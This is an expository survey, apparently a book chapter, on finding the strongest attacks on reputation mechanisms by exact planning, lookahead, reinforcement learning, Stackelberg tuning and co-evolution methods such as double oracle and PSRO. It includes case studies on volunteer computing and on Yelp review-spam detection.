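In *The Reputation Lag Attack*, Sirur and Muller study slow warnings in general. They define a reputation-lag attack as any case in which an attacker profits because a user accepts a deal that the user would have refused with full knowledge of the attacker's past, so the attacker does not need to behave honestly first. They argue that Kerr and Cohen's re-entry attack, which has no honest phase, is a reputation-lag attack.

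In Sirur and Muller's model, users pass on what they know at random times, and the attacker gets occasional chances to act. At each chance he can treat one user well, cheat one user or do nothing. Users judge him by the numbers of good and bad deals they have heard about. They can use any rule under which good deals help, bad deals hurt and a newcomer is acceptable, such as the beta score with a threshold of 0.5. To be on the safe side, Sirur and Muller assume the attacker knows in advance exactly who will talk to whom and when.

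Sirur and Muller's main theorem concerns plans in which no user ever refuses the attacker. If reputation doesn't decay, the attacker can rearrange such a plan to do all the good deals first, then wait, then cheat, and every user will think at least as well of him at every moment as under the original plan. They prove this by swapping neighbouring actions, since moving a good deal earlier gives news of it more time to spread and moving a fraud later gives news of it less. They conclude that the worst attacker cooperates, waits and then cheats.

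This would make the search much easier. An attacker with 20 chances to act can choose from about 3.5 billion sequences of good deals, waiting and frauds, ignoring the choice of victims, but only 231 of them follow the three-phase pattern.

But the conclusion is a little stronger than the theorem, which compares users' opinions of the attacker, not the number of successful frauds. Suppose two users refuse anyone with a known fraud and no good deals. They first talk after the attacker's second chance to cheat, and then talk again after each later chance. If he cheats one user at the first chance and the other at the second, both frauds succeed. If he waits until the third and fourth chances, the second user hears about the first fraud and refuses. Both users then think better of him than under the first plan, but he has cheated only one of them. A search limited to the three-phase pattern could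 therefore miss an attack that exploits an early period when users don't talk.

The theorem also depends on users giving old and new deals equal weight. If deals lose weight as they age, an attacker who behaves honestly for a long time and then waits wastes effort. Sirur and Muller therefore suggest this decay as a simple defence. But decay might only change which attack is best, because bad reports fade too.

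Sirur and Muller also prove that faster communication among users never helps the attacker once news of the good deals has reached everyone and the cheating has begun. They further prove that deciding whether he can commit a given number of frauds without any good deals is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with its size. They infer that the optimal attacker is computationally infeasible. This gives a site owner only limited reassurance, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and an attacker can make money with a plan that is good but not optimal.

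### Looking a few steps ahead

When the state space is too large to solve, an attacker can still look a few moves ahead, as a chess program does. Choo and colleagues built COMPARS to do this. Each time a buyer picks the attacker for a transaction, the program builds a new tree of what might happen over the attacker's next $k$ actions, finds the most profitable branch, and takes the first action on it.

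The other users make this harder than chess, because there are many of them and they act partly at random. Before each of the attacker's moves in the tree, COMPARS generates 15 random sequences of what the others might do, using models of how they choose providers and rate them. It then continues from just one of the 15 resulting states, the one where the attacker's trust score is about average. With two possible actions and five steps, the program generates 465 sequences for one decision. Following all 15 outcomes at every step would produce about 24 million branches.

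An attacker who plans using the average outcome can misjudge his risk. If half the outcomes leave him just below the buyers' threshold and half leave him well above it, the average is above the threshold, but he has an even chance of losing his customers.

The experiment compared three mechanisms in an eBay-like market with 100 users:

- EigenTrust, which relies on a few pre-trusted members.
- PeerTrust, which has no pre-trusted members and starts everyone with the highest score.
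- TNA-SL, which gives most weight to direct experience.

The attacker was a seller who could either cheat or give good service, and he wanted to reach a profit of 60. An honest sale earned him between 1 and 10, with higher scores bringing more, and a fraud at the same score earned twice as much. At best, he could reach his goal with three frauds, while honest service at just above the average score would take 12 sales. Choo and colleagues measured resilience by the number of transactions he needed, so a higher number meant a better mechanism.

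The attacker finished sooner under all three mechanisms when he looked further ahead. With one step of lookahead, EigenTrust was much more resilient than the other two mechanisms, but with five steps it was about as resilient as TNA-SL. A designer who tested only against the one-step attacker would have missed that a longer lookahead could remove EigenTrust's advantage over TNA-SL.

A three-step lookahead was enough to cut the number of transactions sharply under EigenTrust and TNA-SL, but PeerTrust required a longer one. Choo and colleagues attribute the EigenTrust result to its pre-trusted members, whose ratings carry so much weight that the attacker quickly learns whom he must not cheat. Under PeerTrust, the attacker's high starting score protects him at first, so his best strategy is to cheat repeatedly from the beginning. Because his first few actions barely affect his score, he can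 learn little from a short lookahead.

The results also depended on how the other users were modeled. In one test, Choo and colleagues made buyers' ratings less reliable, so that a fraud more often got a good rating. The attacker then needed fewer transactions, and when ratings were unreliable enough, his best strategy was to cheat every time. EigenTrust was weakened most, because its pre-trusted members had become unreliable too. In another test, buyers demanded higher scores, and the attacker had to do more honest business before he could cheat.

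Choo and colleagues warn that other user models, payoffs or goals could lead to different conclusions. Their attacker also had few options and couldn't open a second account or post a false rating. A tester can add such actions to the framework, but each one widens the tree of possible sequences. Going from two actions to five raises the number of five-step sequences from 32 to 3,125.

### Learning by trial and error

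Reinforcement learning finds a plan by acting, seeing what each action earns and gradually favouring the actions that led to more. The attacker doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, or even the reputation formula. In Q-learning, a standard version, he keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total he can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action he moves the estimate towards the reward he got plus the best estimate for the state he reached:

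$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\big[r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The step size $\eta$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves. (Over long runs, a discount factor usually reduces the value of later rewards.)

In the three-round market above, suppose all estimates start at 0 and $\eta=1$. In his first attempt, the seller cheats immediately, earns 1 and gets no more customers, so his estimate for cheating in the first round becomes 1. In his second attempt, he happens to be honest in the first round and cheat in the next two. His estimate for being honest in the first round is only 0.25, because he hasn't yet learned what a good report is worth. If he repeats this sequence, that estimate rises to 1.25 on the third attempt and reaches the correct value of 2.25 on the fourth.

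If he had always chosen the action with the highest estimate after his first attempt, he would have kept cheating immediately and earning 1. A learner has to keep trying actions that look bad, and a long honest phase looks bad for a long time before it becomes profitable. Q-learning with a table of estimates reaches the best plan in the long run if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the step size suitably. In a large market, however, he will never visit most states. Practical systems therefore replace the table with a neural network that estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from similar ones, but they generally lose the guarantee of reaching the best plan.

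Sundar's thesis, *Learning-Based Attack and Defense on Recommender Systems*, uses reinforcement learning to attack recommender systems. Many shopping sites suggest products that people with similar tastes liked. In a shilling attack, someone creates fake user profiles with ratings that push one product up or down. These profiles must also rate other products, and those ratings determine which real customers they resemble. Sundar's attacker treats the recommender as a black box and learns which other products to rate so that the promoted product reaches more people. The thesis also reports catching about 92% of spam reviewers, but that figure is for a separate detector of deceptive reviews and doesn't measure how well the learned attack works or how easily a site could stop it.

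### Choosing between planning, lookahead and learning

Of these methods, only exact planning lets a tester draw a firm conclusion from a low result. If the best plan in the model gains little, no other sequence of the modelled actions gains more. But the tester has to specify every probability and keep the market small or simple enough to solve.

Limited lookahead needs a simulator that can restart from any state, but it doesn't need a list of all the states. The computation it requires depends mostly on how many steps ahead it looks. With two actions and 15 samples, looking 20 steps ahead would take nearly 16 million simulated sequences for a single decision. Looking further ahead matters most when the reward for good behaviour comes late. In the three-round market, an attacker who looks one step ahead cheats at once and earns 1, while one who looks two steps ahead finds the plan worth 2.25.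 COMPARS may make short lookahead seem more effective than it would be elsewhere, because its attacker earns more on every sale as soon as his score rises. A cheat who had to trade honestly for 45 days before benefiting would gain little from looking five sales ahead.

Learning requires the least knowledge of the mechanism but usually the most trials. On a live site, every trial could use up an account or involve a real victim, so a tester would normally train the attacker on a simulated copy. Results can vary between training runs because they depend on what the learner happens to try.

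When lookahead or learning finds no damaging attack, a tester can check the search by running it on a market small enough to solve exactly. If the search misses the best plan there, its failure to find a damaging attack on the full market is weak evidence that the mechanism is sound.

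## Choosing the mechanism's settings against its strongest attacker

Most reputation mechanisms have settings that a designer must choose, such as how fast old reports fade or how high a score buyers should demand. Automated search for attacks can help with this choice. The designer lists candidate settings, searches for the attacker's best response to each, measures how well the mechanism does against that attack, and keeps the candidate with the best result.

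Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and then picks the response with the highest payoff for himself. Let $U(s,a)$ be the payoff to the mechanism's owner under setting $s$ and attack $a$, and let $b(s)$ be the attacker's best response to $s$. The owner wants the setting that maximises $U(s,b(s))$.

Staab and Engel let the attacker move second because he can study a mechanism for a long time and then attack it under another name. In the doctoral thesis that extends their paper, Staab adds that a sophisticated attacker could run the same tuning procedure to learn which setting it selects.

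When two attacks are equally profitable but harm the owner differently, Staab and Engel assume that the attacker picks the more harmful one. Exact ties are rare in a simulation, but an attacker who gives up 1% of his profit might do far more damage, so a careful tester would also look at attacks that are almost as profitable as the best one.

### A mechanism with two settings

Staab and Engel tuned a mechanism for volunteer computing, in which a project such as SETI@home sends pieces of a large calculation to strangers' computers. The project's server, called the master, has no cheap way to check the results, and a dishonest worker can save effort by making them up. The master therefore mixes $m=100$ real work units with $n$ challenges, which are units whose answers it already knows. The worker can't tell them apart. If he gets $n_+$ challenges right and $n_-$ wrong, the master estimates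 his error rate as

$$\hat e=\frac{n_-+1}{n_++n_-+2}$$

and throws away the whole reply if the estimate is above 0.1. A newcomer gets 100 challenges and can get nine of them wrong without rejection. Challenges use up computing time, so the master sends fewer to workers it trusts. A worker with a trust value of 0.93 and little uncertainty gets about 12, and a single wrong answer among those leads to rejection.

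The trust value is the beta score $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$, but here $a$ and $b$ are running averages of the right and wrong challenges. The first setting, the ageing factor $A$, is the weight of the newest reply:

$$a\leftarrow A\,n_+ +(1-A)\,a,\qquad b\leftarrow A\,n_- +(1-A)\,b$$

Suppose a worker has a long clean record and gets 12 challenges each time, which puts his trust at 0.93. He then gets six of the 12 wrong. With $A=0.9$ his trust drops to 0.54, but one clean reply brings it back to 0.89. With $A=0.1$ it drops only to 0.89 and barely rises after the next clean reply. A higher $A$ therefore makes trust fall further after wrong answers and recover faster after clean replies.

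The second setting, the exploration parameter $B$, controls how strongly the master prefers trusted workers. It picks a worker with trust $t$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Bt}$, apart from a correction that favours workers it knows well. With $B=1$, a worker at 0.95 is only 1.1 times as likely to get the next job as one at 0.85. With $B=21$, he is about eight times as likely. (Staab and Engel describe the effect of $B$ the wrong way round in their text, but Staab's thesis has it right.)

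### Breeding attacks with a genetic algorithm

A worker could follow too many plans to test, so Staab and Engel built a smaller attack space from six patterns, most named after waveforms. Each pattern has up to two parameters, an error rate $p_1$ and a whole number $p_2$ that controls the timing. The last column gives each pattern's share of the best responses that the search found.

| Pattern | Errors in the worker's replies | Share |
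|---|---|---|
| Random | A new random rate each time, up to $p_1$ | 8.6% |
| Constant | Always $p_1$ | 14.3% |
| Dirac | Honest for $p_2$ rounds, then one reply with rate $p_1$, then the same again | 42.9% |
| Sine | Rises and falls smoothly between 0 and $p_1$ | 17.1% |
| Square | Jumps between 0 and $p_1$ | 8.6% |
| Saw | Climbs towards $p_1$, then drops to 0 | 8.6% |

A genetic algorithm searches by imitating natural selection. This one started with a population of 128 attackers, each with a random pattern and random values for its parameters. Every generation went through the same steps:

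1. **Fitness.** The program simulates 512 games of 1,024 rounds for each attacker and averages his earnings. A rejected reply earns nothing. An accepted one earns credit for all $m+n$ units, plus one point for each wrong answer, since he did no work for it.
2. **Selection.** An attacker with fitness $f$ becomes a parent with a probability proportional to $e^{Sf}$. The selection pressure $S$ was 15, so an advantage of 0.1 in fitness makes him about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen.
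3. **Crossover.** Two parents produce a child that takes some parameters from each. A Dirac attacker with an error rate of 0.3 and a wait of 20 rounds, crossed with another whose values are 0.1 and 8, might produce one with 0.3 and 8.
4. **Mutation.** A tenth of the children get a random change, such as a slightly different error rate or a new pattern.
5. **Stopping.** The search ends when the best fitness has hardly changed for several generations, or when it reaches a limit on their number.

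(The population and simulation sizes are $2^7$, $2^9$ and $2^{10}$. Text copies of the paper that lose the raised exponents show them as 27, 29 and 210.)

One generation of the genetic algorithm takes about 67 million simulated rounds, and the designer must run a full search for each candidate setting. Staab and Engel recommend running the simulations in parallel. They chose a genetic algorithm because it can handle patterns, whole numbers and continuous rates together, but they acknowledge that it may not find the best attack.

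Some features of the 2009 search made it more likely to miss strong attacks. The parameter $p_2$ is a waiting time in one pattern and sets the rhythm of a wave in another, so a child could inherit one parent's pattern with a value of $p_2$ that made sense only for the other parent's. The search also had no explicit rule for keeping its best attackers, so a good attack could disappear by chance. In the thesis, Staab copies the two best attackers unchanged into each new generation, a practice called elitism. He also gives the child a 75% chance of inheriting the fitter parent's pattern.

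### What the tuning found

The Dirac pattern, in which a worker behaves well and then attacks, made up 43% of the best responses (the shares in the table are consistent with 15 cases out of 35). Staab and Engel say this pattern was by far the most effective and that the others often died out during the search.

They don't report how long the winning attackers waited or how many errors they made, and the strikes may have been mild. A well-trusted worker who answers 12 challenges with a 10% error rate has only a 28% chance of getting them all right. His expected reward is about 35 points, compared with 112 for a reply without errors, so a heavy strike is a poor choice for him under these rules. Staab later found, with somewhat different payoffs, that when few workers were malicious, they had to return mostly correct results because otherwise the master would choose their honest competitors.

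The best setting was $A=0.4$ and $B=21$, which gave the master an average of 83.0 points per round against its worst attacker. With $A=0.1$ and $B=1$ it got 80.9, and with $A=0.9$ and $B=26$ it got 81.7. (One sentence in the paper reverses the best pair, but the table and the graphs support the order given here.) The master gains a point for each correct result in an accepted reply and loses a point for each challenge. It always sends at least five challenges, so it can score at most 95.

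The gain of 2.1 points over the poor setting is less than 3%, and Staab and Engel give no margin of error. The highest of many noisy averages also tends to be high partly by luck. A designer could check for this by rerunning the top few settings with new random numbers.

Staab and Engel noticed that results became more erratic at high values of $B$. They attribute this to trust mattering less and the master choosing more randomly, which contradicts their own formula. A more likely reason is that the master settles too early on workers who happened to look good at first. Staab gives the same reason in the thesis for poor results when $B$ rises quickly and most workers are malicious.

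### Whether the result is an equilibrium

Staab and Engel state in Theorem 1 that the selected setting and the attacker's best response form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own strategy while the other side's stays the same. They argue that the owner has no reason to switch settings because the attacker would respond to the new one, leaving the owner no better off. But the definition requires the attack to stay fixed while the owner switches, so their proof doesn't establish the theorem.

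A small example shows that the theorem is false. The owner chooses between settings A and B, and the attacker between attacks x and y. Each cell gives the owner's payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Attack x | Attack y |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Setting B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the owner commits to A, the attacker prefers x and the owner gets 2. If the owner commits to B, the attacker prefers y and the owner gets 1. The tuning procedure therefore selects A. But A and x are not a Nash equilibrium, because the owner would get 3 by switching to B while the attacker stayed with x.

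The same thing would happen in Staab and Engel's model if they also tuned the rejection threshold. Accepting a reply with error rate $e$ earns the master $100(1-e)-n$ points, while rejecting it earns $-n$, so accepting never earns less. The trust values depend only on the challenges, so against any fixed schedule of errors the master would do best to accept everything. Rejecting replies is useful only because attackers adjust their behaviour to avoid it, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not account for that adjustment.

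Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, study a similar game, in which a defender places sensors and an attacker chooses routes past them. They show that when neither side randomises, the leader-follower outcome is a Nash equilibrium if and only if the leader's choice is also the best reply to the attack that follows it, and they give an example in which this condition fails. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, claim that neither side would benefit from deviating under their leader-follower defence. That claim needs the same caution, because their attacker's goals need not be the opposite of the victim's.

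The mistake doesn't remove the reason for tuning this way. The only Nash equilibrium in the example is B and y, which gives the owner 1, so committing to A is worth twice as much. If the best responses are correct, the selected setting is still the best commitment among the settings tried. The owner has to keep to it, though. If he retunes against x, he moves to B, the attacker moves to y, and the owner's payoff falls to 1. (Repeated adaptation of this kind can therefore end somewhere worse than a single well-chosen commitment.)

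The result also depends on knowing what the attacker wants. Setting A gives the owner a payoff of 2 against an attacker with the payoffs in the table, but 0 against one who plays y by mistake or out of spite. Setting B gives the owner at least 1 against any attacker. An owner who is unsure of the attacker's goals might reasonably prefer B, even though the tuning procedure ranks it lower. Staab and Engel acknowledge that they assume a perfectly rational attacker, and suggest that later work should allow for attackers who choose badly.

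The owner can do better with a secret mixture of settings than with either one alone. Suppose the owner uses A slightly more than half the time, and the attacker knows the odds but not which setting is in force. The attacker still prefers x, and the owner now gets almost 2.5. At exactly half, the attacker is indifferent and may choose y, which leaves the owner with 0.5. Lin and colleagues found the same difficulty in their game, where there may be no best mixture if the attacker breaks ties against the defender, only mixtures whose payoffs get ever closer to a limit. Staab and Engel considered mixtures but thought it would hardly be feasible to compute their payoffs in practice.

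Finding the best setting can also be much harder than finding the best attack. In Lin and colleagues' game, finding the attacker's best route past a known set of sensors is a shortest-path problem, which a computer can solve quickly, but finding the best sensor placement is NP-hard. McMahan and colleagues report a similar gap for their problem. Staab and Engel had only two settings, so they could avoid this difficulty by trying a range of values for each.

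### Counting the cost to honest users

A rule that trusts nobody can't be gamed, so a designer who measured only the attacker's gain would rate it as perfect. In the small market from the previous section, a newcomer's score was just high enough to sell. If buyers demanded 0.6 instead of 0.5, no newcomer could make a first sale, so nobody could build a record, and both fraud and trade would fall to zero.

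Staab and Engel avoid this result because their master earns points for correct work and would lose $n$ points per round by rejecting everyone. In the thesis, Staab deducts 10 points for each rejection, compared with a maximum gain of 10 points per round. He also tests every setting without attackers and gives that case 30% of the weight in the final score, so a setting that works poorly among honest people loses points even if it stops every attack.

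However, the payoff counts only the master's losses, not those of honest workers. An honest worker in the 2009 model gets 0.22% of answers wrong. With 12 challenges, about 2.6% of the worker's replies contain at least one wrong answer to a challenge. The master discards each of these replies, and the payoff includes the lost results but not the credit the worker loses. If honest workers leave because of this, the master will eventually suffer too, but a simulation with a fixed set of honest workers won't show it.

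Permanent exclusion is a more serious version of the same problem. Staab warns that a blacklist can catch honest workers who had one bad day, and suggests using it only when both the trust value and its uncertainty are low. This would probably let more dishonest workers escape the list, so the designer has to decide how many honest workers to exclude wrongly in order to catch more dishonest ones.

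The payoff also assumes that when the master accepts a wrong answer, it loses only the missing result. That may suit a project that can tolerate a few bad pixels in a rendered film. If a false result could ruin the whole calculation, the designer should subtract more for it, and a different setting might then be best. *Defending against fake VIP in scant transparency information systems with QoS differentiation* instead has a server trust some requests without inspecting them, and balances the effort saved against the losses from clients who abuse that trust.

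Making a reputation mechanism harder to manipulate sometimes makes it rank honest users less accurately. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) proposes a system that rates authors on several signals and ranks them by the lowest one, so that inflating a single signal doesn't help. Fake identities, collusion rings and floods of machine-written papers lost rank in simulations with artificial data once they grew beyond a small scale, but honest authors' ranks also matched the quality of their work less closely. Reporting only the first result would make the rule look better than it is.

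### How a missed attack misleads the choice

The procedure compares settings by the worst attack found against each one, so a setting looks better than it is if the search missed its worst attack. Each cell in this invented example again gives the owner's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Steady cheating | Behave, then strike | Open new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting P | 80, 10 | 75, 20 | 40, 50 |
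| Setting Q | 78, 12 | 70, 25 | 65, 30 |

If the attack space contains only the first two attacks, the attacker's best response to either setting is to behave and then strike. P gives the owner 75 and Q gives 70, so the designer chooses P. If the attacker can also open new accounts, P gives only 40 and Q gives 65, so the designer has chosen the worse setting and expects almost twice the payoff P will give.

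Trying more settings makes this problem worse. If the search misses the strongest attack in one setting out of ten, independently each time, then with 35 settings there is a 97% chance that at least one looks safer than it is, and the designer will choose the one that looks safest. It therefore makes sense to search much harder for attacks on the few settings that look safest than on the rest.

Lin and colleagues point out that omitting some of the attacker's options can make the defender's estimated payoff too low as well as too high. The estimate is too low, and the setting looks worse than it is, when the missing attack would benefit the attacker more but harm the defender less than the attack he appears to prefer.

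In Staab's thesis, testing only a small proportion of attackers would have hidden a weakness. Staab tuned how fast $B$ increases over time and how much a worker's error rate may vary before the master gives the worker's older record less weight. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the only proportion tested in the 2009 experiment, the master did about as well as with no attackers. When half were malicious, settings that combined a large tolerance for variation with a fast increase in $B$ did badly. At 90%, the effect of a poor choice was even clearer. A designer who tested only the 10% case would have had little reason to avoid those settings, although an attacker with enough fake accounts could raise the proportion to 50% or 90%.

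## Letting mechanism and attackers adapt to each other repeatedly

Staab and Engel's procedure searches once for the strongest attacker against each setting, picks the winning setting and stops. In co-evolution, the attackers and the mechanism keep adapting to each other, and each is scored against the other.

In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that co-evolution has no explicit measure of success, because a candidate's score depends on its opponents. This makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. An attack that gains 5 in the tenth round may be better than one that gained 20 in the first, when the mechanism was weaker.

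### The basic loop

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Choose a starting mechanism.
2. Hold the mechanism fixed and search for the attack that gains the most against it.
3. Hold that attack fixed and change the mechanism so that it does as well as possible against it, counting the cost to honest users.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither side can improve or the computing budget runs out.

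If both searches are exact and the loop stops because neither side can improve, the result is a Nash equilibrium. But the loop may never stop. Suppose a review site has one inspector, who each day checks either new accounts or rating rings, which are groups of users who rate each other. The site loses whatever an attacker gains, and he gains nothing from a method the inspector is checking. If they aren't checked, new accounts earn him 6 a day and a rating ring earns him 3. He can also bribe real customers, which earns him 1 a day whatever the inspector does.

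If the inspector checks new accounts, the attacker switches to a ring. The site then checks rings, so he goes back to new accounts, and the site returns to where it started. Each change is the right answer to the latest attack, but the site makes no progress. (Cycling and forgetting of this kind are among the main reasons that a hardened mechanism can fail later.)

### Keeping earlier opponents

A hall of fame is a list of the strongest opponents from earlier rounds. Each new mechanism is tested against the attacks on the list as well as the latest one. If the site in the example judges each setting by its worst result against the list, it settles on checking new accounts every day. The attacker then uses a ring and gains 3, less than the 6 the site would lose by always checking rings.

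This version is guaranteed to find a setting with the smallest worst-case loss if the attack space is finite, both searches are exact and the attacker's gain equals the site's loss. Each pass either adds a new attack to the list or ends the process, so the process must end. At that point, no attack does more damage to the chosen setting than the worst one on the list, and every other setting has at least as high a worst-case loss against the list. Single-pass tuning gives the same answer but needs a separate search for every setting. The guarantee no longer holds for a hall of fame that saves time by testing new mechanisms against only a random sample of the list.

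In fictitious play, each side responds to the average of the other side's past choices. In the example, the inspector's choices drift towards checking new accounts two thirds of the time and rings one third. At those frequencies, new accounts and rings both earn the attacker an average of 2, and bribery still earns 1. The site can then choose each day's check at random with those frequencies. It loses less than it would by making the same check every day, as long as the attacker can't predict the choice.

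Double oracle reaches the same mixture more directly. An oracle here is a procedure that returns a best response, and each side has one. The method keeps a short list of strategies for each side, solves the small game between the lists exactly, and asks each oracle for the best response to the solution. Suppose the lists start with "check new accounts" and "use new accounts":

- The attacker's oracle returns the rating ring, which gains 3.
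- With the ring on the list, the site's oracle returns "check rings".
- The small game now has two strategies on each side. Its solution is the mixture above, with a loss of 2.
- Neither oracle can improve on this, so the process ends. It has also ruled out bribery without ever adding it to the list.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) generalised these methods as policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. A learning program replaces the exact oracle, and simulations estimate the payoff of every stored strategy against every other. The designer chooses the mixture of stored opponents that the next learner trains against. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives the basic loop, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights from the game limited to stored strategies give double oracle.

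| Method | Where it leads | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | A Nash equilibrium, if it stops | Exact best responses; it may cycle forever |
| Hall of fame, judged by the worst case | The single setting with the smallest worst-case loss | Finite attack space, exact searches, attacker's gain equals owner's loss |
| Fictitious play | Average frequencies approach a Nash equilibrium | Two sides with exactly opposed payoffs, and some other classes of game |
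| Double oracle | A Nash equilibrium | Finite game, exact best responses |
| PSRO with equilibrium weights | A Nash equilibrium, given enough rounds | Finite game; the learner always has some chance of finding an improvement if one exists |

Double oracle can take a very large number of rounds. It may have to add every strategy before it stops, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that in some games with many steps and hidden information, the number of rounds grows exponentially. Most practical runs therefore end early, and then the choice of which mixture of opponents to train against matters. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a learner trained only against opponents drawn from the current equilibrium may do badly in situations those opponents never produce. They give every stored opponent a minimum probability, so that the learner keeps meeting all of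 them.

A Nash equilibrium may also be the wrong target when the attacker's gain differs from the owner's loss. In the earlier game with settings A and B, the owner could get 2 by committing to A, but the only equilibrium gave it 1. Double oracle would end at that equilibrium. When the gain and loss are equal, the owner's equilibrium mixture is also the best mixture to commit to.

### Measuring exploitability

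Let $u(m,a)$ be the attacker's gain from attack $a$ against mechanism $m$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the attack space. The exploitability of $m$ is

$$E(m)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}u(m,a)$$

In the inspection game, it is 6 for always checking rings, 3 for always checking new accounts and 2 for the best mixture. Papers on games often use the word for a pair of strategies instead. They add up what each side could still gain by switching, which for exactly opposed payoffs comes to

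$$E(m)-\min_{m'}u(m',a)$$

This is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium, so it measures how far the process still is from one. A site owner deploys only the mechanism, so $E(m)$ matters more to him.

A learned attack $\hat a$ is one member of $\mathcal{A}$, so its gain $u(m,\hat a)$ is a lower bound on this maximum, though luck can inflate the measured gain, as it can with the payoffs of settings. For a result that no search could improve, Bighashdel and colleagues report a suitably modest reading: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

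The gap can be large for reputation mechanisms, because an action brings a benefit only after it has changed what many others think. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained a single agent to do as well as possible among others who followed a fixed reputation rule. Whenever the best strategy depended on the partner's reputation, four standard learning methods produced agents that treated everyone the same. A method that traced the effect of each action through the reputation scores reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. The agent wasn't attacking anything, but a tester who used one of the standard methods could easily mistake a failure to learn for a sound mechanism.

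PSRO can also fall far short of its guarantee. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, tested it on matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, where random play breaks even on average against anyone. They measured exploitability by the worst result against 43 hand-written bots, which also gives only a lower bound on exploitability. PSRO with a neural network as its oracle lost to its toughest opponent by an average of 423 points.

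Hennes and colleagues then replaced the network with a language model that read the opponents' code, or a summary of it, and wrote a best response as a program. The best version of this method lost by only about 25 points, though results varied widely between runs. Code has another advantage for testing a reputation mechanism, because the designer can read the attack and see which rule it exploits.

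### Fake reviewers against five detectors

Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, let attack and defence adapt to each other on real review data. A spammer posts five-star reviews to promote chosen businesses on Yelp. The site ranks all reviews by how suspicious they look and removes the top 1%. The spammer has five ways of choosing which account posts the next review:

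- **IncBP** uses the account that looks least suspicious to a method that spreads suspicion between linked accounts and businesses.
- **IncDS** uses the account that adds least to a dense cluster of reviews.
- **IncPR** uses the account whose behaviour looks most normal.
- **Random** picks any of the spammer's established accounts.
- **Singleton** opens a new account for every review.

The first four use "elite" accounts, here meaning accounts with more than ten reviews. The site has five detectors. GANG and SpEagle spread suspicion through the network of accounts and reviews, fBox looks for small groups of odd links, Fraudar looks for dense clusters, and Prior scores suspicious behaviour.

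Dou and colleagues measure damage by revenue rather than by the number of fakes missed. The damage, which they call the practical effect, is a business's revenue after the attack and the clean-up minus its revenue before. They calculate revenue with a formula from marketing research, which starts from a baseline of 1 and adds 0.035 for each star of the business's average rating and another 0.036 for each star of its average among elite reviewers. A detector can therefore catch hundreds of fakes from new accounts and still do little to reduce the damage if it misses the fakes from elite accounts.

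The table gives the damage in the Chicago data, where the spammer posted 450 reviews for 30 businesses.

| Attack | GANG | SpEagle | fBox | Fraudar | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IncBP | 4.89 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 1.42 | 4.91 |
| IncDS | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| IncPR | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.07 | 4.91 |
| Random | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| Singleton | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

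Fraudar does much better than the other detectors against two of the attacks, but a spammer who knows that the site uses it can switch to IncDS or Random. The five detectors' worst cases are within 0.02 of each other, so choosing a detector by its worst case would achieve almost nothing.

The near-identical values probably come from the damage formula. If the table adds up the damage over all 30 businesses, elite accounts raise revenue by about 0.14 more per business than new accounts do. At 0.036 per star, the average elite rating must have risen by about four stars. That is hardly possible on a five-star scale, unless the calculation gives businesses without elite reviews an elite rating of zero. In that case, a single surviving elite review produces almost the full damage, which would also explain why four of the detectors barely reduced the damage even when they caught 80% of the fakes.

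#### How the two sides adapt

The spammer keeps a probability $p_k$ for each attack, and the site keeps a weight $q_l$ for each detector. Both start out equal. Training lasts 50 episodes, and each episode works as follows:

1. For each target business, the spammer draws an attack using his current probabilities and posts the reviews.
2. The site gives each review $r$ the score $\sum_l q_l d_l(r)$, where $d_l(r)$ is the suspicion from detector $l$, and removes the top 1%.
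3. The program calculates the damage to each target and divides it among the fakes that survived. Elite fakes get a larger share.
4. Attacks that did more damage than average become more likely. The detector weights move so as to raise the scores of the most damaging survivors.

Both sides change in every episode, so neither finishes a best response before the other moves. The spammer's rule also limits how far he can specialise, because the program squeezes his rewards into a range from 0.27 to 0.73 before adding them up. An attack that he uses in every episode therefore ends up with at least about a third of the weight of the best one, whereas a best-responding spammer would drop it.

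Dou and colleagues present the result as a Nash equilibrium but don't prove that the process reaches one. The usual existence theorem covers a site that picks a detector at random according to $q$. This site blends the detectors' scores instead, and a small change in the blend can push a whole group of reviews across the 1% line.

The spammer only reweights his five attacks and the site only reweights its five detectors, so no new attack or detector can emerge. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that a real spammer may use an attack that was missing from training.

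#### Results

During training, the weight on the Singleton attack decreased, while the weights on the other four attacks rose and fell with no clear leader. The site put more weight on the Fraudar detector and less on fBox. On all three Yelp datasets, the damage stayed below the worst case for any single detector.

That standard is easy to meet, because it compares a mixture of attacks with the single worst one. If the spammer used all five attacks equally often against SpEagle alone, the damage would average about 4.0, well below 4.91, because a fifth of the targets would get the weak Singleton attack. But the damage also stayed below the worst case when Dou and colleagues left Singleton out, so Singleton can't be the whole explanation. The result also held when the spammer spread the reviews over 5 or 15 days and mixed in four-star ratings, and when the spammer posted one-star reviews to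 harm the targets instead.

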